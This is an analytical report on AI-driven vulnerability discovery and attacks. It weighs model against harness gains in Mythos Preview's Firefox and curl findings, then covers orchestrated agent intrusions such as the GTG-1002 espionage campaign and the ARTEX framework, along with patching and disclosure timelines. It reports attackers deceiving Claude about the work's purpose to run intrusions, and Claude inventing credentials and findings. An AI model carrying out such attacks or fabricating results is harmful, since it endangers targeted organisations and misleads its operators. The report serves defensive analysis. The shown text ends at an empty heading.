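The number of vulnerabilities found in Firefox rose twelvefold with a newer model, but the harness changed too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that scanning with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox, while Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities fixed two versions later. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Firefox's developers built their own harness after fixing the first bugs Anthropic sent them. They tried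 it with Opus 4.6 before they used Mythos Preview, and even the older model found many unknown and complex vulnerabilities. The new harness therefore probably accounts for some of the increase, and a larger search may account for some as well.

### Skill, spending and the rise in reported flaws

A recent rise in recorded vulnerabilities is similarly hard to attribute. Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The monthly number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. Better searches and bigger searches both find more flaws, so the increase may not be due to the new model alone.

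The May count of flaws found is about 3.6 times the baseline. If spending had risen by the same factor and each dollar had found as many flaws as before, the count would have risen this much without any improvement in the models. If the easiest flaws run out first, spending would have had to rise further.

Epoch AI can't tell how much of the surge came from better models, because spending rose too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model credits through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and OpenAI started a similar effort called Daybreak. Epoch AI also couldn't directly measure how well models find flaws in source code, because in June 2026 it knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for that skill.

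Accounts from companies with access to Mythos Preview don't show how much depends on the model. The security company Palo Alto Networks, for example, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was referring to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Epoch AI's best guess is that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies mainly in making fewer false reports and judging better which flaws matter. The second part looks doubtful, because maintainers have since often rated flaws less severe than Claude did.

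Epoch AI also cited the experience of curl, the data-transfer program. In May 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), received the results of a Mythos Preview scan that someone else had run on about 178,000 lines of its code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

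Curl is an unusually hard target. Its developers test it constantly, and other AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier systems had found whatever Mythos Preview could have found.

Later discoveries make that explanation less convincing. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low. The scan's finding is presumably among them, but another had been in the code since 2001, so the scan had missed it. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project would bring forward a release because one of the 22 flaws it was about to fix was "rather significant". By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

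In May, curl still had flaws that AI tools could find. A single Mythos Preview scan had missed most of them, which is unsurprising given that Anthropic ran its system about a thousand times on OpenBSD. Many people made the later discoveries, using different tools and probably spending far more in total, so the discoveries don't show that those people had a better model or harness than whoever ran that scan.

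Other individual reviews of curl also had modest results. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues, of which the project had so far confirmed one as a vulnerability. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a larger batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's free scanning service sent in November. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The team had recently become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, so the confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with the one in May.

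### An experiment that would settle it

To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, researchers need to vary each independently. The CyberGym scores that He et al. report for Google's Co-RedTeam come close to a small version of this experiment.

| Model | Best single agent | Full team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 37.3% |

How much the model matters relative to the orchestration depends on which models are compared. Moving from the single agent to the team added about 15 percentage points with both the older and the newer model, while moving to the newer model added only about five or six, so the orchestration mattered roughly three times as much in that comparison. The team later scored 74.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 37 points more than with Gemini 3 Pro. Even if some of that gain came from changes to the team, the model could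 easily have mattered more than the orchestration in this second comparison.

The budget also has to be the same for every combination. A team that uses ten times as many tokens as a single agent should be compared with ten attempts by that agent. Equal spending would also test Fort's claim that many cheap searches can replace a few expensive ones. For example, a run with a strong model might cost $50 and have a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw, while a run with a weak model costs 50 cents and has a 1% chance. The weak model would be cheaper, because it would need an average of 100 runs and $50 to find the flaw, while the strong model would need two runs and $100.

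The cost of checking reports can make the weak model more expensive than the strong one. If one run in five produces a false report that costs $20 to check, checking adds $400 to the weak model's 100 runs and $8 to the strong model's two. This brings the total from $50 to about $450 for the weak model, and from $100 to $108 for the strong one. If the weak model has no chance of recognising the flaw, more runs won't help. Any comparison therefore has to include checking in the budget and some very hard-to-find flaws in the test set.

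Some recent studies use parts of this design. *SWE-Test* (2026) compares model-harness pairs on finding vulnerabilities and gives each pair 24 hours on the same computer. This doesn't equalize cost, since one model may be far more expensive to run for a day than another. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* goes further towards separating the effects of the model and the harness. It compares 24 configurations on a real codebase. It also takes four of them and varies only the background information that the harness supplies, to test whether the value of that information depends on the model.

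Because models may have memorized published flaws, the decisive test of how much the model and the harness each contribute would use flaws new to both the models and the harness developers. Researchers could plant some, as DARPA did, and add real ones that maintainers had confirmed but not yet disclosed. Each combination of model and harness would search the complete code several times, without hints about where to look. Reviewers would then judge whether each reported flaw was real, without knowing which combination had reported it.

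On Fort's view, ordinary models in a good harness should find about as many serious flaws as Mythos Preview for the same money. If he is wrong, Mythos Preview should repeatedly find some serious flaws that the other models miss in every harness, no matter how many times they are run. The researchers would have to score exploits separately, because the result for exploits may well be different.

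## What attackers have done with orchestrated agents

The best-documented attack in which AI agents directed other agents took place in September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The attackers used Claude Code, a coding agent that anyone could buy.

In many other attacks, a person directs every stage and uses a model for help. News reports tend to call these "AI attacks" too. A person working this way can attack only as many targets as their time allows, whereas an orchestrator can work on dozens at once.

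### People using agents as helpers

In June 2025, Anthropic identified a campaign it called "vibe hacking". The intruders started with remote access they had already compromised and directed the work themselves.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a larger case. In 2025 and 2026, one capable operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. The models surveyed hundreds of servers and helped revise exploits faster, but the operator still directed every stage.

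CSIS wrote after the announcement of Mythos Preview that the Mexican case was more typical of AI-assisted attacks than any autonomous attack. It expects groups with moderate resources to gain the most, because they have the skill to check a model's output but lacked the staff to work quickly or at scale. Less skilled attackers often can't tell when a model's code is wrong, and the leading state agencies already had most of these abilities.

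Some groups fall between the two ways of working. In August 2026, Cisco's threat researchers described a criminal group, UAT-10147, that uses agents to attack government, media, technology and gaming organisations. According to the security company ReversingLabs, one of the researchers called the group's approach "semiautonomous offensive orchestration".

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

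Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic has "high confidence" in this attribution but doesn't set out its evidence. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks, says only that the group has a "likely China nexus".

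The operators chose roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Their system then split each attack into small tasks, assigned these to several instances of Claude Code, and combined the results over sessions lasting several days.

Anthropic describes Claude both as the orchestrator and as the "execution engine" inside a larger automated system. As with Provos's IronCurtain, the most likely explanation is that a model divided up the work while ordinary code kept track of the stages. The operators relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools, and their own development focused on connecting Claude to them.

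The agents surveyed the targets, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and reported their findings. Once a human operator approved, the agents broke in, collected login details and used them to reach other systems. They then sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators also decided whether to use stolen logins on especially sensitive systems and which data to keep. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic estimates that each attack needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

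In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, the agents worked for two to six hours to extract data from a company's database, while the person worked for five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests. The company can see only what people do with Claude, so the estimate may leave out work that the operators did elsewhere, such as building the system or studying the targets. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.

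Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group got into between a tenth and a sixth of its targets. Anthropic believes this was the first documented case of agents getting into confirmed high-value targets, including major technology corporations and government agencies. The group apparently passed its access to other teams, so the damage may have continued after Anthropic banned the accounts.

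Claude also invented results. It reported login details that didn't work, and some of its supposedly important discoveries were already public. The attackers therefore had to check their agents' findings, as Cloudflare's engineers did. Testing a login is easy, though each failed attempt may alert the target. Recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes more knowledge.

Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out technical indicators, the traces that would let other organisations check their networks for the same intruders. It also names no victims. Anthropic says it shared information with the affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, but nobody else can verify its account of how autonomous the attacks were. The company also stands to benefit from that account, because it presents the campaign as a reason for defenders to use Claude.

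### The rise in attacks since September 2026

Software makers released patches at a record rate in the summer of 2026, but attacks had not risen to match by 22 September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

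The NCSC attributes these attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses built for authorised security testing that attackers have used against other people's systems. Attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. ARTEX, the framework attracting the most attention, coordinates a team of agents. It appeared as free software in July, and the FBI has traced malicious use of it back to at least August.

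This timing suggests that a new harness can make existing models more dangerous. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that many of the attackers he tracks use older models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). But open-weight models were also improving, and attackers may have copied one another, so the timing doesn't prove that the harness caused the rise.

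*FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a campaign by Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft reported in October that the group had used ARTEX after compromising the software company ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the attackers gained privileged access to an organisation's systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

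CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to Vapor Panda, a group based in China that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers planted malware at nine of them, fewer than one in twenty. Such a low success rate would be discouraging if each attempt took a skilled person a week, but much less so if agents do most of the work. At the same rate, attackers who targeted 2,000 organisations would plant malware at about 90.

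An attack on the European Commission reportedly involved ARTEX. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, Kobie (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government reported AI attacks on its digital infrastructure.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA said in early December that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It gave no total and didn't separate failed attempts from break-ins.

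On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns that had been running around the world since at least October. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The FBI described ARTEX as an example of a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, points out that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

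Reuters surveyed 16 security companies, which reported increases in breaches of between 30% and 100%. Some were turning victims away because they had no staff left to help, though Kobie notes that not every company agreed that the industry was struggling. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that the Israeli company Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October. The sample is small, and all 16 companies sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat. But companies lose revenue when they turn customers away, so exaggeration is a less likely explanation for their doing so.

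### How investigators recognise an agent's work

A victim can see an intruder's traffic but not the software that produced it, so investigators often infer from an attack's behaviour that an agent was involved. The FBI lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the immediate use of newly discovered login details as signs of an agent. Ordinary attack programs are also fast, so speed alone is weak evidence. A sensible change to a failed request is better evidence, because it suggests that something has read the error message.

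ARTEX can leave traces of its own, but attackers can alter them. Evidence that someone is running the tool also doesn't show that they are attacking anyone. A search of web data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, of which 7,596 first appeared after GitHub stopped hosting the code. The Hacker News notes that some of these pages belong to researchers and authorised testers.

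Anthropic's account of the division of labour in GTG-1002's attacks is detailed because the company could read the instructions the group gave to Claude. But Anthropic can't see attacks that use other companies' models, and nobody has a comparable view of open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines. The best-documented cases may therefore be untypical, because they come from attackers who used a model that its developer was monitoring.

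Statistics can also combine attacks that AI carried out with attacks by people who use AI. CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. CSIS cites this figure but warns that most of the attacks relied on existing methods. The number could rise simply because more groups use AI for routine work such as writing emails.

### Flaws that AI found and attackers used

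Attackers have used flaws that agents found for them, as GTG-1002 did in 2025.

Loui described a more recent case at a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in, but didn't say which systems to examine or how. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. The agent made the technical decisions that the operator in Mexico had made at every stage. CyberScoop's account doesn't establish whether several agents shared the work.

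The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it has seen are new. Agents could still have found flaws for themselves, because a flaw of a familiar type can go unnoticed in a particular piece of software. For example, programmers have long known that an order form should reject negative quantities, but a shop's owner may not know that its form accepts them. The CVE catalogue mostly leaves out organisations' private software, so it is a poor record of how often attackers use such flaws.

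These cases differ from Mythos Preview's discoveries in operating systems and browsers, where one flaw can expose millions of machines. None of the autumn warnings identifies a zero-day in widely used software that an AI system found and attackers then exploited. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since investigators who recover an exploit may be unable to tell whether a person or a model found the flaw.

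At least one group seems to have been preparing for something close to this. *FBI warns AI can carry out cyberattacks in hours* (Okeke, 2026) reports that in November, Google's researchers found an exposed server with an AI system built to exploit weaknesses before companies could patch them. That description could cover both n-days and zero-days. The server shows what its owner intended, but not whether any attack succeeded.

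Many attackers don't need an unknown flaw, or even a flaw in a program. In a case Microsoft investigated, an agent searched public code for accidentally exposed login keys, and within five minutes it was taking data from a company's protected store. The FBI says agents quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. Agents are well suited to finding such mistakes because the work takes more patience than ingenuity.

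### What agents speed up and what still limits attackers

Orchestration helps most with work that attackers can split up and check quickly. Agents can survey many organisations at once, try each login on every system it might open, and change a request as soon as it fails. They can also sort through stolen files for valuable ones. The NCSC says the frameworks are faster and more exhaustive than human attackers without such tools, and cheap to run at scale.

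It also says they "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. CISA likewise describes the same tactics against the same vulnerabilities, only faster and against more organisations at once. That speed and scale still increase the risk, because many organisations were protected mainly by attackers' lack of time. Martin quotes the NCSC's warning that a forgotten key "might once have gone unnoticed for years" but can now turn up in minutes.

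People still choose the targets, and in the campaigns documented so far they also oversaw the agents' work. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, so a spy agency still has to decide which ministry's files are worth reading. Having to choose targets limits attackers less than it seems to, because naming one takes moments. Fully automatic selection would matter most to criminals who don't care who their victims are.

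Criminals face a harder limit in making use of what they take. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) says that the wave of intrusions, known in the industry as "Black October", overloaded even ransomware gangs. These gangs make a victim's files unusable, or threaten to publish them, and demand payment. The headline of TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes hackers as too busy to collect ransoms.

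Faster break-ins don't increase a gang's income in proportion, because the gang still has to negotiate each ransom. A gang might spend 40 hours breaking into a company and another 40 negotiating. If agents cut the break-in to four hours, each attack takes 44 hours instead of 80, so the gang can handle fewer than twice as many victims unless it also automates the negotiation or hires more people. Organisations whose attackers never demand money may still have lost their data.

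Spies have a similar problem with reading what they steal, but agents already do part of that work. GTG-1002's agents sorted data by its intelligence value and wrote records of each intrusion, which made it easier to hand access to another team.

Agents working at this speed have difficulty staying unnoticed. Okeke reports that Microsoft's investigation of one Storm-0940 campaign found more than 151,000 failed login attempts by ARTEX, at times 2,900 a minute. The NCSC considers current frameworks easy to detect because their activity is so conspicuous, but it warns that future ones may be built for stealth. Slower agents would be harder to notice but would lose some of their advantage, though an attacker running hundreds of intrusions in parallel might accept that.

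Detection also helps only if the response comes in time, and a person who reads an alarm after an hour is too late to stop an agent that starts taking data within five minutes. The FBI therefore advises organisations to automate their first responses, such as cancelling stolen login details and isolating affected machines, and to have staff review them afterwards. The NCSC says established security practices would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but organisations now have less time to adopt those practices before an agent finds the weaknesses they have missed.

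## Whether fixes keep pace with discovery and exploitation

Developers who find a flaw before releasing a program can fix it before anyone is at risk, so making flaws easier to find should help defenders in the long run. Developers also have the source code, which people attacking commercial software usually lack, and a single fix can protect every user.

Carlini and colleagues support this argument with the history of fuzzing. When fuzzers were first used at scale, some people feared that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but services such as OSS-Fuzz now do a great deal to protect open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course. But they caution that attackers could benefit first if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". A draft that leaked from Anthropic in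 March 2026 warned of models whose exploits would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026).

The comparison with fuzzing is imperfect because fuzzers only produce crashes, whereas models can also build exploits, often by working from a published patch. Publishing a patch therefore also helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. Decades of old code are still in use, so for now the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly people write and install fixes.

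### More recorded flaws and more exploited ones

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts were already more than double the 2025 total, with almost seven weeks of the year left.

The rise has also been getting steeper. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, shows 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months. If its count is comparable with CVE.ICU's, about 40,000 more CVEs were added by mid-November, or roughly 16,000 a month.

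Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI. Part of it occurred because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers.

According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of vulnerabilities. At that rate, if the total rose from 48,150 to 100,222, defenders would have to deal with about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of about 670.

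These numbers are rough. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because more organizations can now issue CVEs, which inflates only the number recorded. The share for 2026 is also incomplete, since attackers will exploit some of this year's flaws in later years. Counting only exploited flaws avoids the first problem. Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would reach about 210, an increase of two-thirds.

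AI companies seem to have found and reported few of the exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited two. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the number would have been about six. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similarly low figure for all AI-discovered flaws. This is some evidence that discovery is helping defenders, although many of these flaws are recent and attackers may not have got to them yet.

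Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and advisories than to search for unknown flaws.

The number of fixes doesn't show how much safer software has become, either. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that such totals mislead because some bugs are far easier to exploit than others. Microsoft researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) likewise find in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small group of CVEs.

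If an organisation knew which one of every seventy flaws attackers would exploit, it could fix the others more slowly. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to set priorities by evidence of exploitation, which of their systems are exposed, and what a break-in would cost the business. However, evidence of exploitation appears only after attacks have started.

### Reports and fixes in Anthropic's ledger

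Anthropic's public ledger of its findings in open-source software had 7,349 entries on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 were marked fixed and that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. It had yet to report 193, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity points out that the number marked fixed had grown by only 15 since early September, while the ledger had gained 4,613 entries.

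The figure of 217 undercounts the fixes. Anthropic knows of 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the flaws among the 629 that have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

Even 629 fixed flaws are only 12% of the 5,087 reported to maintainers. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. Although the share with a fix doubled in a little over five months, the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers released about 23 fixes a week.

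Many of the 4,458 may never need a security fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without first having an outside firm check them, as some maintainers had asked. Some of these reports will be false, and others will describe ordinary bugs, like most of the batch that curl received in November. Many reports are also recent.

Reporting flaws to maintainers is also a bottleneck. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers through them. Some of the other findings were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

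The ledger also leaves out software that its owners search themselves. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have access to Mythos Preview and can fix what they find without telling anyone. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability, so the figure isn't comparable with the 629. Still, fixing is easier for an organisation that controls the code and pays the people who work on it.

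*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla has a paid security team for Firefox and was able to handle these and the 271 that Mythos Preview later found.

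A small search effort can also get most of its findings fixed. KIberblick's publisher runs its own AI search of open-source software and has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and 80% of those findings now have fixes. It averaged eight findings per project, about the same as Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports each project receives doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. The publisher credits its practice of checking every finding and attaching a reproducible proof, but it is describing its own work and may have chosen more responsive projects.

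### How long a system stays exposed

A system is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day its owner installs the fix. Suppose a vendor publishes a patch, attackers need 5 days to build an exploit from it, and a company installs the patch after 20 days. The company is exposed for 15 days. If agents cut the attackers' time to 1 day, exposure rises to 19 days. If the company then installs the patch after 10 days instead of 20, exposure falls to 9 days.

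In general, if *F* is the time until the fix is installed and *E* is the time until an exploit exists, both counted from the patch's release, then

exposure = *F* − *E*, or zero if the fix comes first.

Attackers who need only a day to exploit a flaw after its patch is published can gain at most one more day by working faster. The company could still save ten days by installing patches sooner, so slow installation accounts for most of the remaining exposure.

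Faster exploits matter most to organisations that used to patch in time. If exploits take 1 day to appear instead of 5, a company that installs fixes in 5 days goes from no exposure to 4 days of it. A company that takes 87 days goes from 82 days of exposure to 86, which hardly changes its position.

The median time to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). These are the flaws that organisations have most reason to patch quickly.

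Measurements of the time between a vulnerability's publication and its exploitation vary widely. *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited CVEs that the security company CrowdSec tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers first tried to exploit 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) examined 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation. The gap was more than a year for 47% of them.

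Much of the disagreement arises because the sources record different events. CrowdSec records the first attack its network of servers detects. CISA's catalogue records when the agency listed a flaw, which can be long after attacks began, and it includes many flaws that were public for years before the catalogue existed. CrowdSec's figures are therefore the better guide to how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. Heaton's figures show that attackers keep exploiting old ones, so a late patch is still worth installing.

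CISA's catalogue can lag exploitation by weeks. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a batch of vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free health-record program used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were exploiting five of them within 24 hours on decoy copies VulnCheck had set up. By 4 December, CISA had added none of OpenEMR's flaws to the catalogue.

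Exposure is longest when an exploit exists before the patch, because *E* is then negative and exposure exceeds the time it takes to install the fix. In Heaton's data, about one in eight flaws had confirmed exploitation on or before the day of publication. An early attack somewhere doesn't mean an attack on every exposed organisation, though this is less reassuring since the autumn's mass campaigns.

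### Why fixes take weeks

Writing the patch is now a small part of the time it takes to fix a vulnerability. In Cloudflare's example of a typical repository, agents find and check 80 bugs and draft fixes for them in about 14 hours, spending about five minutes on each fix. The ten or so critical bugs then take 5 days to fix in production, and the others take 15 to 20 days. Cloudflare staggers the changes because releasing 80 patches at once would probably break something.

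At Cloudflare, a person reviews every fix before it goes into the codebase. The company considers this rule non-negotiable because a model left to patch freely will fix a security bug but break an unrelated feature or add new bugs, as a few of Mythos Preview's early patches did. As the search got faster, Cloudflare's bottleneck moved from finding bugs to reviewing and releasing fixes.

According to Cloudflare, more than one security team now aims to have a patch in production within two hours of a CVE's release. Regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work, can take a day, and a team whose tests take that long can meet the target only by skipping them. Cloudflare warns that the bugs missed as a result tend to be worse than the original flaw. In the shop example, a hurried patch that rejects every negative quantity might also stop the shop from processing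 refunds.

Cloudflare's times are close to a best case because it employs the people who review the fixes and runs the software itself. Most open-source maintainers have neither advantage, and many are volunteers.

Until recently, maintainers complained mainly about worthless reports, like the ones that overwhelmed curl's bug bounty. Anthropic writes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that maintainers have since gone from receiving "mostly slop" to high-quality reports. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed by November partly support the claim.

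Better reports can mean more work for maintainers, because a valid report requires a fix, tests, a release and often an advisory, whereas they can close a worthless one once they recognise it. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports. The team no longer has to handle these reports confidentially, but attackers can read them.

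Some software can't be updated quickly. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the examples of critical infrastructure and programs that follow a flawed shared technical standard, where the standard has to change before the programs do.

Old versions are a similar problem. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the software security company Chainguard describes a collection of more than 40,000 AI-generated findings in over 500 projects. Maintainers had already fixed many of the flaws in the current version, sometimes years ago, but nobody filed a CVE, so people still running old versions get no warning. Maintainers usually won't patch code they have since rewritten. Their advice to upgrade is sound, but some users can't follow it.

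Chainguard sees responsible disclosure as its bottleneck, not writing patches. But it has produced about 2,000 patches for those 40,000 findings, so patches may run short as soon as disclosure speeds up.

### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high- or critical-severity vulnerability, and 45 days for any other. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, down from 45. Anthropic says it is making these changes because different models increasingly find the same bugs, and it reports seeing more of these rediscoveries. Others may therefore find a flaw before a 90-day deadline passes.

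Assuming an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in any 30-day period, the chance over 90 days is 27%. A fix after 30 days would cut it to 10%. But if the deadline passes without a fix, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if it makes maintainers work faster, and the slow pace of fixes since May gives some reason to doubt that it would.

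Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or a temporary remedy with its reports where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It will negotiate separate timetables for software that can't be fixed in time. The new deadlines won't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, so maintainers won't face a 30-day limit on a report that may be false.

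### Making flaws harder to reach

Cloudflare thinks many security teams will waste time and money trying to patch ever faster. It recommends designing systems so that a flaw does less harm before it is fixed. Defences in front of a program can block the input that would trigger the flaw, and barriers inside the program can stop an attacker who takes over one part from reaching the others. Cloudflare also recommends being able to install a fix everywhere at once, without waiting for each team to do it.

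The shop's owner could have the web server refuse any order with a negative quantity before it reaches the faulty order software. The flaw would remain, but customers couldn't exploit it, and the developer would have time to test a proper fix. For equipment that nobody can update, such a filter may be the only protection.

Cloudflare sells such defences, so it benefits from this advice. The security researcher Halvar Flake independently supports it, calling attack surface reduction (limiting the parts of a system that an outsider can reach) "the one thing that reliably works". Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes him on an Anthropic effort that used Claude to do this in 25 open-source projects. Closing off a rarely used feature can protect against undiscovered flaws in it, whereas a patch usually removes only one flaw.

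Barriers also have limits, partly because they are software with flaws of their own. Mythos Preview can combine several minor bugs to get past more than one barrier, and it has broken through some standard browser defences in tests.

Catching flaws before release is still the surest way to reduce exposure, and the long-run argument for defenders depends on it, but the most thorough searches are too slow and expensive to run on every change. Cloudflare's full scan of a complex repository takes hours, so the company runs it periodically on existing code and recommends smaller, cheaper harnesses for checking new code. Those harnesses will miss some flaws that a full scan would find, and an attacker can run a full scan of any open-source program on the day it is released.

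## What tests before release show about a model's risk

AI companies and outside evaluators test new models for their ability to find flaws, build exploits and break into practice networks. Each result comes from a particular set-up, which includes the harness around the model, the tools it can use, and its limits on time and tokens. Changing the set-up can change the result a great deal, as Google's experiments with Co-RedTeam showed.

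A test before release is more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails. Breaking into a practice network shows that the model can do it, but a failure may be due to a poor harness or too small a budget rather than a lack of skill.

### Tested and available capability

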